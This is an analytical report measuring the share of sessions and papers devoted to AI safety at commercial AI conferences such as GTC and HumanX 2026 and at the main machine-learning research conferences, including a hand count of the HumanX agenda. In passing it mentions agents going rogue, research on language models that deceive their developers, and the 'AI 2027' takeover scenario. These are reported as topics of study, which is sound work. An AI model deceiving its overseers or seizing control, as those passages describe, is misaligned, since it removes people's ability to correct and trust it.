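# Funding and attention for AI safety at commercial AI conferences

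## Kinds of AI conference and meanings of safety

Some AI conferences are trade events, where companies show products and look for customers and investors, and others are scientific meetings, where researchers present papers. AI safety is work on preventing harm from AI systems, although people at these events use "safety" for several different activities. Companies spend enormous sums on making AI more capable, and many safety researchers worry that too little money and attention goes to controlling it. Conference programmes offer some evidence on this, because they are public and someone chose what to include. Readers need to know who made those choices and what they meant by safety to interpret that evidence.

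### Three kinds of event

An industry conference is an event for vendors, buyers and investors, where companies can buy exhibition space and often a place in the programme. Some belong to a single vendor. The best known of these in AI is GTC, which NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, holds in San Jose. NVIDIA (2026) expected more than 30,000 people there in March 2026, and arranged events for startups and venture capital firms and a question session for financial analysts.

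NVIDIA largely controls what appears on stage. Outsiders can submit research posters, which NVIDIA refuses if they are promotional or lack technical depth. For the rest of the 2027 programme, its call offers only a "Content Interest Survey". The speakers in NVIDIA's *GTC 2026 Recommended Sessions* include its own managers and people from companies that use its products, such as an Amazon executive on running shopping advertisements with NVIDIA software. NVIDIA also restricts sponsors. Under its *Terms and Conditions*, they may not demonstrate competing products or show competitors' logos, and they need approval for every demo. Without permission, they may not take part in a competing event within 50 miles, from five days before the conference until two days after it. The same document mentions "sponsored talks or sessions", meaning those whose place in the programme a company has paid for.

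A four-day GTC pass cost $2,525 at the regular rate and an exhibition-only pass cost $930, while online access was free. If all 30,000 visitors had paid for the full pass, tickets would have brought in about $76 million. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted in the keynote at least $1 trillion of revenue from 2025 through 2027. Ticket sales are so small compared with that figure that GTC is better understood as marketing for NVIDIA's chips.

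HumanX, by contrast, is an independent trade and investor conference that has to make its money from the event itself. The *HumanX* page of the National Venture Capital Association, the American trade body for venture investors, advertised 6,500 attendees for the April 2026 meeting in San Francisco. HumanX's *2026 Registration* page listed the full pass at $3,995 and a pass for qualified startup founders at $950, with free entry for approved corporate buyers and the press.

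HumanX's free tickets for buyers came with a condition. For the 2025 event, its *SolutionBridge Program* scheduled one-to-one meetings between buyers and vendors, and buyers who came to the event but attended fewer than half of their meetings could be charged the full ticket price. Vendors get these meetings as part of a sponsorship contract or buy them separately, so a good part of what HumanX sells is time with buyers.

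Speakers reach the HumanX programme through selection or sponsorship. On its *Get Involved* page for the September 2026 Amsterdam event, HumanX promises to choose speakers for their expertise, with "No paid slots". For San Francisco, however, sponsors could have a masterclass included in their contract or buy one. HumanX lists masterclasses and other sessions in the same timetable, and identifies the sponsored ones only by a line reading "Sponsored by", as with "The Agent Governance Playbook", sponsored by the data-security company Rubrik. The two statements are compatible if a masterclass does not count as a speaking slot, so anyone counting sessions has to decide whether it does.

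Some conferences also hold *pitch competitions*, in which founders present their companies to investors. HumanX's are open to companies founded in 2021 or later that have raised less than $10 million. In one of them, which Google Cloud sponsors, 5 to 15 startups pitch to venture investors for $15,000 in prize money, according to HumanX. Every applicant gets a discount on an exhibition kiosk.

The main programme of a research conference, by contrast, consists of peer-reviewed papers. The three largest in machine learning are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers submit papers, other researchers review them, and more senior researchers, called area chairs, weigh the reviews and recommend acceptance or rejection. ICML uses double-blind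 review, meaning that authors and reviewers are not supposed to know each other's names, and requires reviewers to have published at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. In 2026 it received 24,661 submissions and accepted 6,552, or about 27% (ICML, 2026). NeurIPS also selects its tutorials for scientific merit and the presenters' expertise, and accepted 19 of 62 proposals (NeurIPS, 2026).

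Companies pay to exhibit at these conferences, and ICML charged them between $1,000, for book publishers, and $100,000. Exhibitors paying $80,000 or more could apply to give a talk, workshop or demonstration in the Expo, the part of the conference set aside for industry. NeurIPS likewise opens its Expo only to its two highest classes of exhibitor, reviews their applications, and tells them that the Expo is not for pure sales or marketing. Every ICML package except the book publishers' also includes a recruitment database, and in 2024 NeurIPS described itself to exhibitors as "an extraordinary recruiting opportunity".

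For its 2019 meeting, NeurIPS (2020) reported $5.3 million from registration and $3.7 million from sponsors, who thus supplied about 41% of the total. It paid for the core scientific programme entirely out of registration fees, and used sponsors' money for the Expo, the booths and most of its diversity and inclusion work. ProPublica's *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Inc* page, which uses tax filings, shows revenue of $10.8 million in the year to May 2024, of which 25.3% was "contributions". These are probably sponsorship, although the filings don't label them that way, because contributions for the year to May 2020 were $3.66 million, almost exactly what sponsors gave for the 2019 meeting. If so, sponsors now supply a smaller share of the budget, though losing a quarter of revenue would still be serious. Companies more likely influence the papers themselves through the authors,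 many of whom work for the sponsoring companies, than through sponsorship.

A safety session is therefore evidence of different things at different conferences. A session at GTC shows that NVIDIA thought the subject would help its customers or its sales. An unsponsored talk at HumanX reflects the organisers' guess about what their audience wants to hear, while a masterclass on trustworthy agents shows that a vendor expected to find buyers. An accepted ICML paper shows that researchers chose to work on the problem and that their peers thought the work was good enough to accept.

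### Four meanings of safety

Frontier safety is work on preventing severe harm from the most capable AI systems. It covers misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and dangerous misuse, such as help with building weapons. One example is "From Theory to Traction on Aligned AI", a talk at HumanX 2026 by Emmett Shear of the startup Softmax.

Responsible AI is the wider category, which also includes fairness, privacy, transparency and reliability. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines it as the practices and governance meant to make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial and ensure they perform as intended. At HumanX, Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation led a roundtable in this category, "Whose Safety? Whose AI? Gendered Harm and the Majority World".

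AI security means protecting AI systems, and the organisations that use them, from attack, data theft and misuse. One example from Huang's GTC keynote is OpenShell and NemoClaw, NVIDIA software for companies that run AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The software enforces policies on what agents may do, restricts their network connections and controls where private data goes.

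Engineers were working on the safety of cars, robots and other machines long before modern AI. They use the term "functional safety" to mean that a machine should not injure anyone when a part fails or a person walks into its path. At GTC, the warehouse-equipment company KION was using NVIDIA's technology to monitor autonomous robots through cameras mounted on the building and to draw virtual safety fences that move as conditions change.

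These meanings overlap. Preventing the theft of a dangerous model is both security and frontier safety. Stanford HAI treats security, safety and robustness as parts of responsible AI. Its example of "safety" is an industrial control system that returns to manual operation when its readings go out of range, which most people in frontier safety would call engineering. It is also hard to tell from a session's title whether it covers safety, or which kind. A search of the HumanX agenda for the word "safety" would find Dad's roundtable but miss Shear's talk on alignment. Another HumanX talk, "Is AI Eating Security?", could be about attacks on AI systems or about AI taking over the work of security companies.

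### The safety share

The safety share is a fraction:

safety share = safety items ÷ all items of the same kind

The share of a conference devoted to safety can be measured in sessions, papers, staff or dollars, but it means little until someone states which items count as safety. In a hypothetical trade conference with 100 sessions, one is about frontier safety, 6 are about fairness, privacy or transparency, 9 are about AI security and 4 are about the engineering safety of robots and cars. The other 80 cover topics such as chips, sales software and fundraising.

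| What counts as safety | Sessions | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety only | 1 | 1% |
| Also fairness, privacy and transparency | 7 | 7% |
| Also AI security | 16 | 16% |
| Also the engineering safety of machines | 20 | 20% |

The organiser could truthfully advertise that a fifth of this four-day programme is about safety, even though 99% of it does not address the gravest risks of AI.

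The percentages also depend on which agenda entries are included in the total. HumanX lists breakfasts, receptions and badge collection in its agenda alongside the talks. Adding 25 such entries to the invented programme would lower the 20% to 16%. If half of the 100 sessions were sponsored and the frontier safety talk was not one of them, excluding sponsored sessions would raise the 1% to 2%. A plain count also gives a keynote in front of thousands the same weight as a roundtable for a dozen people.

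Researchers who count papers face the same choices and have made them differently. For *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a team at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil searched the titles of conference papers for words related to ethics. This method takes little work and is easy to repeat, but it misses any paper whose title uses other words. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) assembled part of its collection of safety papers from a list of 35 labs and from selected individual authors, so inclusion depended partly on who wrote the paper. The list includes Anthropic, Google Research and Meta, which also do a great deal of capabilities work (research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more). A rule based on employers would count an Anthropic sales talk at a trade show as safety unless someone also checked the topic.

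### Sessions, papers, staff and dollars

Even with the definition fixed, the choice of what to count matters because each measure captures something different. Sessions show how organisers and sponsors divide an audience's attention. Papers show what researchers finished, submitted and got past reviewers, but leave out the preprints, reports and blog posts in which much frontier safety work appears. A staff count shows how many people a company has assigned to the problem, though not whether anyone acts on their findings. Dollars show the resources committed, but the price of computing distorts the comparison.

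An AI company might have 1,000 employees who cost $500,000 each and a computing bill of $4.5 billion. If 100 of those employees work on safety and use almost no computing, safety has 10% of the staff but only about 1% of the spending ($50 million out of $5 billion). Both figures are correct, but the staff share is a better measure of how much thought goes into safety, while the spending share better indicates whether the safety team could run a large experiment.

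A conference can have a low share of safety work without neglecting safety. People go to a chip maker's conference to learn about chips, and researchers who study deceptive models have other places to meet. Growth in other subjects can also hide growth in safety. If a conference goes from 20 safety papers out of 1,000 to 60 out of 6,000, the safety share falls from 2% to 1% even though the number of safety papers has tripled. This matters at conferences that grow as fast as ICML, which drew a little over 8,000 people in 2025 and more than 20,000 in 2026. Some safety work also appears in sessions on other subjects, such as a talk about deploying agents that spends ten minutes on permissions.

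A low share shows that safety is neglected only if one also assumes that the problem requires more work than that. Someone who thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone and someone who regards it as ordinary software will disagree about whether 1% is too little, and more counting will not settle the disagreement. A high share can also mislead, because a vendor can pay for a session on trust to seem more careful than it is, which critics call safetywashing.

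Searches in December 2026 found no published study that measures safety's share across industry conferences. Research papers are far better covered. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analyses 69,290 papers from ten research venues between 2020 and 2025, none of them a trade event. The nearest equivalent for commercial events concerns computer security. *Who Shares What?* (2024) compares the talks, speakers and sponsors of academic and industry security conferences, and examines whether more frequent sponsors of Black Hat, a large industry event, also had more talks there. The sponsorship analysis is limited to Black Hat because it was the only industry conference in the study with sponsor records covering several years.

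## Safety in the programmes of industry conferences

Of the 336 sessions at HumanX 2026, only one was clearly about frontier safety, judging by the titles. Another 51 dealt with safety in a wider sense, usually security, corporate governance or whether an AI product can be trusted. Together, these 52 sessions made up 15.5% of the programme. They were most common in one area of the exhibition where every talk had a sponsor.

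HumanX is a single event and may not be typical, but it put nearly its whole programme online and marked the sponsored entries, so anyone can check the count.

### Counting the HumanX agenda

The figures come from an original hand count of entries in HumanX's *Event Agenda* (2026), which covers the San Francisco meeting of 6–9 April. The count excludes about 50 entries for meals, receptions, parties or opening remarks, along with a fun run and a film screening. The remaining 336 include pitch competitions, press conferences, tours of the exhibition and 12 events hosted by partner organisations. Eighty-four, or a quarter, have a named sponsor.

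Each entry then went into one category according to its title. "Governance and compliance" covers rules for AI made by governments or companies. "Reliability and trust" covers whether AI works as promised and whether people have good reason to rely on it, so it includes talks about monitoring software. "Harm to particular groups" covers sessions about people whom AI may treat worse than others.

Titles that fit two groups are classified by the subject they mention first, so "AI Security & Trust: What Builders Can't Ignore" is under security. A few vague titles are classified by the speakers' employers. For example, "Can AI Protect the Enterprise from Itself?" is under security because its panel came from the security companies Mandiant, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike.

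| Subject, judged by title | All entries | Share of 336 | Unsponsored entries | Share of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | 1 | 0.3% | 1 | 0.4% |
| AI security | 15 | 4.5% | 9 | 3.6% |
| Governance and compliance | 14 | 4.2% | 7 | 2.8% |
| Reliability and trust | 21 | 6.3% | 15 | 6.0% |
| Harm to particular groups | 1 | 0.3% | 1 | 0.4% |
| Any of the above | 52 | 15.5% | 33 | 13.1% |
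| None of the above | 284 | 84.5% | 219 | 86.9% |

The only entry on frontier safety is Emmett Shear's "From Theory to Traction on Aligned AI", a 25-minute conversation with a Fast Company journalist. HumanX gave it a good position as the first main-stage talk on Wednesday morning, when little else was scheduled besides breakfast.

Four other entries could arguably count as frontier safety. One is a question-and-answer session with Shear later that morning. Two are discussions of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can), though one of these was billed as covering "Market Reactions". The last is "AI 2027: Hot Takes Only", presumably about the widely read 2025 scenario "AI 2027", in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, wipe out humanity. It began at 3 p.m. on the final day, as the last stage talks ended. Counting all four would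 raise frontier safety to 5 entries, or 1.5%.

Two leading developers of frontier models sent speakers to talk about products. Srinivas Narayanan of OpenAI spoke on "How OpenAI Builds", and Mike Krieger of Anthropic spoke on "The Best AI Products Haven't Been Built Yet". The agenda lists nobody from METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute, which are among the best-known organisations that test advanced models for dangerous behaviour.

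Harm to particular groups also received little attention. The only sessions on it were Nighat Dad's roundtable on gendered harm and, arguably, a roundtable on AI and the loss of entry-level jobs. No title in the programme contains the words "fairness", "bias", "privacy" or "ethics". This is a little surprising, since these are the traditional subjects of responsible AI and many of the companies present must comply with privacy law. Perhaps speakers covered privacy under governance, or perhaps the word no longer attracts an audience.

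The security sessions were mostly about practical problems of running AI inside a company. Separate sessions covered leaked credentials, the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting AI models to other software) and deepfakes on video calls. Steve Schmidt of Amazon spoke on the main stage about keeping humans in control of AI security. Some of this work would also help against a misaligned model, because an agent with few permissions can do less damage whatever its goals. But the titles suggest that the audience was worried mainly about hackers, fraud and careless configuration.

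"Governance" usually meant a company supervising its own AI. "Trillion Tokens a Day: How a Fortune 50 Governs AI at Scale" and Rubrik's session on governing agents were typical. Only about three of the 14 entries were plainly about public policy, including "Who Protects the Public in the Age of AI?", with Magnus Brunner of the European Commission.

Reliability and trust was the largest group of sessions and the closest to ordinary quality control. It included a roundtable on why most AI agents fail in production and a sponsored talk on why finance teams need AI to be 99.9% accurate. "Super Reliability vs. Super Intelligence", a session with the investor Vinod Khosla, discussed reliability alongside superintelligence.

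For comparison with the 52 entries, about 40 titles in the programme mention agents, and more than 25 are about startups and their investors, including six rounds of pitch competitions. The word "safety" appears in two titles and "trust" in 13, a couple of which are about job applicants or impostors on calls.

### What the sponsors added

Sponsored entries in the HumanX programme were more often about safety than the others, although sponsors pay to promote products. Nineteen of the 84 sponsored entries (23%) were in one of the safety groups, compared with 33 of the 252 others (13%). Eight of the 19 would have to be misclassified for the difference to disappear.

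Nearly all of the difference comes from one place, the Agentic AI Pavilion, where companies gave 20-minute talks.

| Type of entry | Entries | In a safety group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage talks, none sponsored | 131 | 21 | 16% |
| Agentic AI Pavilion, all sponsored | 21 | 11 | 52% |
| Other sponsored entries | 63 | 8 | 13% |
| Unsponsored roundtables, Q&As, tours, press conferences, informal discussions and partner events | 121 | 12 | 10% |

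More than half of the pavilion talks were about keeping agents secure, supervised or reliable. Coder, which sells software-development tools, sponsored "10 Governance Controls That Actually Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue". Seekr promised systems that "Humans Can Actually Trust". Outside the pavilion, sponsored entries were about as likely to be about safety as unsponsored ones.

The likely reason is that these companies sell software for running agents, and before giving an agent access to their files, customers want to know what will stop it from making bad mistakes. The market for such controls is growing. Sponsors had less reason to pay for a session on frontier safety, and none did. Few people at HumanX could change how a frontier model is trained, and a vendor with no frontier safety product to sell them would gain little from a masterclass.

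Removing the sponsored entries lowers the overall share from 15.5% to 13.1%. It halves the number of governance entries, from 14 to 7, but makes no real difference to frontier safety. The full agenda therefore gives a misleading picture of how much the organisers cared about AI governance.

HumanX (2026) advertised "No pay-to-play slots" in its summary after the event, and it makes a similar promise to prospective speakers. This seems to be true of the stage talks, none of which has a listed sponsor, but not of the programme as a whole.

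The line between sponsors and invited speakers is also less clear than the labels suggest. Alice, an AI security company, sponsored a masterclass on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the next day its Noam Schwartz sat on an unsponsored panel called "Securing AI". 1Password sponsored a pavilion talk on credentials and also had Nancy Wang on an unsponsored panel about building agents. Nothing in the agenda shows that sponsorship helped either company get a place on a panel, and companies large enough to sponsor a conference also tend to employ people worth inviting.

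Unsponsored sessions may still lack independence. "Governing AI Isn't Optional Anymore" featured Navrina Singh of Credo AI, which sells governance software. The panel on building secure systems included speakers from HackerOne and Cyera, both security vendors. Everything these speakers said may well have been right, but they had a commercial interest in the audience taking the problem seriously.

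### How much the titles can miss

Classifying entries by title involves a lot of guessing. Two passes through the agenda each produced 52 safety entries, but the first had 15 under governance and 20 under reliability and trust, while the second had 14 and 21. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both passes used the same rules.

About a dozen of the 52 are doubtful. "Hyperscaling Trust in the Next Generation of Fintech" is probably about customers trusting a finance app, and "Inside AI's Future: Trust, Culture, and Agentic Commerce" paired a Visa executive with the musician Questlove. About ten other entries were near misses, including a roundtable on autonomous weapons and drones, a masterclass called "Taming Agent Chaos to Deliver Business Process Results", and the four AGI and Shear entries. Dropping the doubtful dozen would lower the share to 12%, while keeping them and adding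 the near misses instead would raise it to 18%.

A plain count also gives a 20-minute talk the same weight as a two-hour pitch competition. The agenda lists start and end times, so entries can be weighted by length instead. The 336 entries total roughly 209 hours. The safety groups take up about 26 of those hours, or 12%, and frontier safety takes up 25 minutes.

Audience size matters more, but HumanX published no attendance figures for individual sessions, so the best available substitute is whether a talk was on the main stage. Of the 45 main-stage talks on the agenda, five were in a safety group and one was Shear's. Frontier safety therefore had about 2% of main-stage slots, several times its share of the full programme. An attendee would have had a reasonable chance of hearing about alignment by going only to the main stage, but would probably have heard nothing about it in three days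 of masterclasses.

Session titles don't always show what speakers discussed. Twenty-six entries are question-and-answer sessions whose titles give only the speaker's name and sometimes a job title. One was with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted AGI for decades and almost certainly discussed it, but the session counts as "none of the above", as does Al Gore's talk, "What We Choose to Hyper-Scale". Two "Showcase Talks" entries cover 15 companies between them, and at least one, ZioSec, sounds like a security firm. Titles can also overstate the attention given to safety. A session called "Building agentic AI you can trust" may be mostly about the sponsor's cloud services.

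The agenda is incomplete. *HumanX: Between Prophecy and Procurement* (Sasha Temerte, 2026), an article about the event in the trade publication Fintech Nexus, mentions several speakers the agenda does not list, including Matt Garman of Amazon Web Services and Ali Ghodsi of Databricks. A later copy of the agenda from HumanX leaves out nine more main-stage talks, including those by OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the nine has a safety title, so using that copy would raise the overall safety share only slightly, to 15.9%.

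Gaps like these cannot raise the frontier safety figure by much. If ten talks were missing and all ten were about frontier safety, which is very unlikely, the figure would be about 3%. The overall figure of 15.5% is much less reliable, and comparing it with another conference's would be unwise unless the same rules were applied to both.

### NVIDIA GTC

GTC is about three times as large. NVIDIA put the 2026 event at 1,000 sessions, 2,000 speakers and more than 450 sponsors. Calculating the share of sessions about safety would require going through the full list, because NVIDIA selects its recommended sessions and live coverage for promotion. The coverage still helps show what NVIDIA means by "safety".

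At industry conferences, "safety" mostly means functional safety. At GTC, NVIDIA announced the general availability of IGX Thor, a computer for industrial and medical equipment that it advertised partly for its functional safety. LEM Surgical and Horizon Surgical Systems were adopting it for surgical robots, and Agility and Hexagon Robotics for humanoid robots. Caterpillar was using it to develop a voice assistant for the cabs of its machines, partly to make operators safer. The sensor maker SICK was working on faster certification of autonomous industrial robots.

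Work on robot safety matters to people near a robot arm, but it has little to do with whether a language model is deceiving its developers. A search of GTC's programme for "safety" would probably return many sessions on robot safety, so a keyword count could make GTC look more concerned with frontier safety than HumanX because of unrelated sessions.

In the keynote, Jensen Huang announced that BYD, Hyundai, Nissan and Geely were joining NVIDIA's robotaxi platform, and described a plan to put such vehicles on Uber's network. NVIDIA's account of that part of the speech covers the partnerships but not the safety of the cars. Other sessions in the programme may well have been devoted to that subject.

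For software agents, safety appeared as something that makes a product fit for business use. GTC had a "build-a-claw" area where visitors could use OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, to make an always-on assistant with a name, a personality and access to tools. NVIDIA told people who brought their own laptops to have no personal data on them, a sensible precaution with this kind of agent. One visitor, Clayton Littlejohn of the insurer Nationwide, said that NVIDIA's NemoClaw added guardrails his company could trust. The message was much the same in HumanX's pavilion, except that at GTC the organiser was also the vendor.

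NVIDIA also ran a show before the keynote with investors and chief executives as guests. Its five themes were accelerated computing, infrastructure, open models, agents, and AI for robots and other machines. Safety was not one of them, though guests may have raised it.

The coverage shows that NVIDIA did not consider frontier safety important enough to include in its highlights of the GTC keynote and the show before it. GTC may still have had sessions on the subject. If its share were the same as HumanX's, it would have had about three, and a live blog could easily omit three sessions out of a thousand.

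### What people who attended reported

Attendees' accounts can supply some of what an agenda leaves out, especially what speakers stressed, but they are selective, and the people writing them often have something to promote.

David Danks, a professor of data science, philosophy and policy, spoke on a panel about global AI regulation at the first HumanX conference, held in Las Vegas in 2025. In a news article published by his university, UC San Diego, he said it was not uncommon for an industry conference to have so few academics. He considered this a loss because academics know more of the available options and can warn companies against ill-informed shortcuts. A university has an interest in publishing that view, but readers can easily check his observation about the number of academics against the following year's programme.

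The 2026 agenda lists three speakers under a university: Fei-Fei Li and Nand Mulchandani of Stanford, and Daniela Rus of MIT. Li also appears under her company, World Labs. A few other professors came as entrepreneurs, including Ion Stoica and Dan Klein of Berkeley, whom the agenda lists only under their startups. Universities produce much of the research on fairness and a fair amount of the research on alignment, so the small number of academic speakers probably explains part of the low count for both.

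The UC San Diego article describes building trust into AI systems as a key topic of the 2025 conference, which drew more than 3,000 people. Companies were advertising data protection and adjustable controls, where they might once have advertised the speed of their models. Danks took this as a sign that they were starting to see the value of giving people some control over AI and their data. In the 2026 agenda, however, reliability and trust makes up only 6% of entries, though it is the largest of the safety groups.

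Both could be right. They concern different years, and the conference had more than doubled in size by 2026, to over 6,800 people by HumanX's figures. Trust also comes up in talks about other subjects, which a count of titles would miss, and a visitor who hears it mentioned ten times in a day will remember it as the theme of the event. The 6% is therefore better read as the share of sessions devoted to the subject than as the share in which it came up.

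The 2025 article also shows a weakness in the 2026 count's rules, which exclude opening remarks on the assumption that they contain only greetings. One of the bluntest warnings the article reports came in an opening address by Stefan Weitz, HumanX's chief executive, who told the audience that hype was making companies and governments irresponsible and quoted J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb.

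Temerte's report on the 2026 meeting is consistent with the agenda: the programme "leaned heavily toward execution", meaning how organisations adopt, govern and benefit from AI. But she also describes frequent talk of the far future. The opening video showed the words "progress" and "safety", followed by "ROI" (return on investment) in flames. Kurzweil predicted AGI by 2029 at the latest, and Gore called AI the most consequential technology ever developed. Attendees could easily have come away with the impression that HumanX had given a lot of attention to the big questions about AI.

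Temerte's examples of these questions are the role of creativity, what it means to be human in a world of agents, and whether AI can extend life. Her examples do not include loss of control over AI systems or their use to build weapons. Her impression therefore conflicts with the count less than it first seems to, because speakers at a conference can talk constantly about how AI will transform civilisation and still say almost nothing about how that might go badly wrong.

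The scarcity of frontier safety at HumanX appears to have been at least partly an editorial choice. According to the UC San Diego article, the organisers said in 2025 that they hoped to move the conversation away from utopia versus dystopia and towards real applications, their benefits and the need for governance. The 2026 programme largely fits that description. If the choice was deliberate, a proposal for a talk on catastrophic risk would have had to overcome the organisers' stated preference as well as competition from other subjects.

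## Safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences

Frontier safety gets much more attention at research conferences than at HumanX, and its share of their papers has grown quickly. In 2019 it was the subject of 0.3% of papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences, about the same as its share of HumanX's sessions in 2026. By 2026 its share of papers had reached 8.3%. These figures come from the AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset released in 2026.

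Stanford HAI also counts papers every year, but its AI Index puts responsible AI at about 8% of papers at the big general conferences, a share that has barely changed since 2019. Both results are probably roughly right, because the Tracker counts papers on a small subject that grew quickly after 2022, while Stanford HAI counts papers on a group of older and larger subjects that grew only about as fast as the conferences.

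### Two ways of counting

The Tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Its creators used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. They defined the AI safety class as work on frontier systems and misalignment, so it matches frontier safety fairly well. The model put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in that class.

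For the AI Index, Stanford HAI searched for keywords in papers from six conferences. ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) are general conferences, while AIES (AI, Ethics and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability and Transparency) specialise in AI's effects on society. Stanford HAI then had people check the papers that matched the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and used a language model to check the titles and abstracts of the rest to confirm that they were relevant.

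The keywords fall into four groups, and a paper can count in more than one. In 2025 Stanford HAI found 641 papers on security and safety, 462 on fairness and bias, 405 on transparency and explainability, and 248 on privacy and data governance.

| Year | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: share of papers | Stanford HAI: security and safety papers | Stanford HAI: all responsible AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
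| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 162 | 329 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 168 | 489 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 215 | 644 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 285 | 696 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 276 | 992 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 521 | 1,278 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 641 | 1,521 |
| 2026 | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The Tracker's 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which is held at the end of the year. Adding it would probably not lower the percentage of safety papers, because the three conferences have had similar percentages and the trend has been upward.

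Anyone can check the Tracker's classifications, because its creators published their instructions to the model and its reasoning for each safety paper. But they admit that the border between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and their summary of the results gives no error rate. Errors matter most for the early years, when there were few safety papers. If the model wrongly classified one in 300 other papers as safety, that would account for all nine safety papers in 2019. If it instead missed ten genuine ones, the true share that year was 0.7%, and the increase since then is 12-fold, not the 25-fold that the creators report. Missing ten papers in 2022 would make much less difference, so the rise from about 1% that year to about 8% in 2026 is a more reliable measure.

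### Why one line rises and the other stays flat

*Whose Safety?* includes separately compiled counts of accepted papers. Its combined totals for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS match the Tracker's exactly in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and differ by one paper in 2024. The disagreement must therefore come mostly from which papers each source counts as safety papers.

Stanford HAI's line is flat because the conferences grew fast. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a subject needed ten times as many papers to keep its share. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of papers at the Tracker's three conferences grew 4.5-fold, while Stanford HAI's responsible AI papers grew 4.6-fold and the Tracker's safety papers grew 83-fold.

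The share was only roughly flat. Dividing Stanford HAI's yearly totals by the papers accepted at the four general conferences gives 9.3% in 2020, 11.9% in 2023 and 9.8% in 2025. These percentages are all somewhat too high because the totals include papers from AIES and FAccT. Shares at individual conferences also varied. AAAI's fell from around 13% in 2024 to 8% in 2025, a large change for one year that might be partly due to the keywords.

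Much of the remaining difference comes from the keywords. Stanford HAI's list for security and safety includes "adversarial attack", "cybersecurity", "fraud detection", "red teaming" and "safety", but not "alignment", "deception" or "oversight". A paper on detecting credit-card fraud could count, while a paper on training a model to follow its developers' intentions would count only if it used a word on the list. HAI lists "interpretability", the Tracker's largest subfield, under transparency rather than security and safety.

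For 2019, Stanford HAI counted 162 papers on security and safety, and the Tracker counted nine. Stanford HAI searched three more conferences, but even if two-thirds of its papers came from those, the remaining 54 would be six times the Tracker's total. The counts probably differ because machine-learning security in those years was largely about adversarial examples, such as photographs altered so slightly that people don't notice but a program misidentifies them. Papers on such examples match Stanford HAI's keywords, but the Tracker's model apparently did not label most of them as frontier safety. That is reasonable, since a small image classifier is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

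By 2025 the Tracker's annual count was higher than Stanford HAI's, at 744 papers against 641, even though the Tracker covers half as many conferences. The two totals are close mostly by coincidence. If the Tracker's 2025 papers had the same mix of subfields as its papers for all years, about 210 were on interpretability and 146 on alignment training, and Stanford HAI's security list has no keyword for either subject. Fewer than 400 of the Tracker's papers would then clearly belong in both counts.

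Stanford HAI's keywords also seem to miss much of frontier safety, including many alignment papers. HAI's percentages imply about 960 responsible AI papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2025. If those included all 744 of the Tracker's papers, only about 215 would be left for everything else in responsible AI, including nearly all the work on fairness and privacy, and that seems unlikely. If the keywords do miss many alignment papers, the share of papers on responsible AI has risen since 2019 under a definition that includes all of frontier safety.

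The Tracker may also overstate the rise. A language model from 2026 will easily recognise a safety paper that uses the vocabulary of 2026, but it may be worse at recognising one from 2019 that worked on a similar problem under another name. Some of the growth could also come from researchers following fashion and describing work they would have done anyway as "alignment". Nobody seems to have measured either effect. Neither could plausibly account for an increase from 48 papers to 999, but both are good reasons not to rely on the exact multiple.

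The results also depend on which conferences and types of paper are counted. AIES and FAccT are small, but 55% and 67% of their papers, respectively, count as responsible AI, so together they supply roughly 300 of Stanford HAI's 1,521 papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) included workshop papers, demos and tutorials from the proceedings, for a total of 102,329 papers from 12 venues. That is nearly 50% more than in the *Whose Safety?* collection, so the same number of safety papers would make up a share about a third lower.

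### Where the two counts agree

Both counts of papers have grown a lot. The slower-growing one, Stanford HAI's count of security and safety papers, quadrupled between 2019 and 2025.

Both counts also rose sharply in 2024. Stanford HAI's count of security and safety papers nearly doubled, from 276 to 521, and the Tracker's count of safety papers rose from 101 to 370, while the Tracker's three conferences grew by only 35%. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and research usually takes a year or so to reach a conference, so the timing is consistent with language models having given people new things to study and worry about. The counts diverged again in 2025, when the Tracker's doubled but Stanford HAI's grew by 23%, more slowly than the conferences.

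Under either definition, fewer than one in ten papers at the general conferences are about safety. The two definitions overlap only partly, so the share of papers that meet at least one of them is higher than the share that meets either one alone. At the three largest conferences in 2025, this combined share could be at most about 14%, which is the figure if no paper met both definitions.

Frontier safety has a much larger share of the papers at the research conferences than it had of the sessions at HumanX, where the broad category had about 50 times as many. The Tracker lists 744 frontier safety papers at the research conferences in 2025, not far short of the roughly 960 that Stanford HAI's keywords found on all of responsible AI. The counting rules differ too much for an exact comparison, but they can't explain such a large difference between the research conferences and HumanX. Researchers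 are much more interested in misaligned models than the vendors at HumanX or their customers were.

### What the safety papers study

The Tracker's model assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields.

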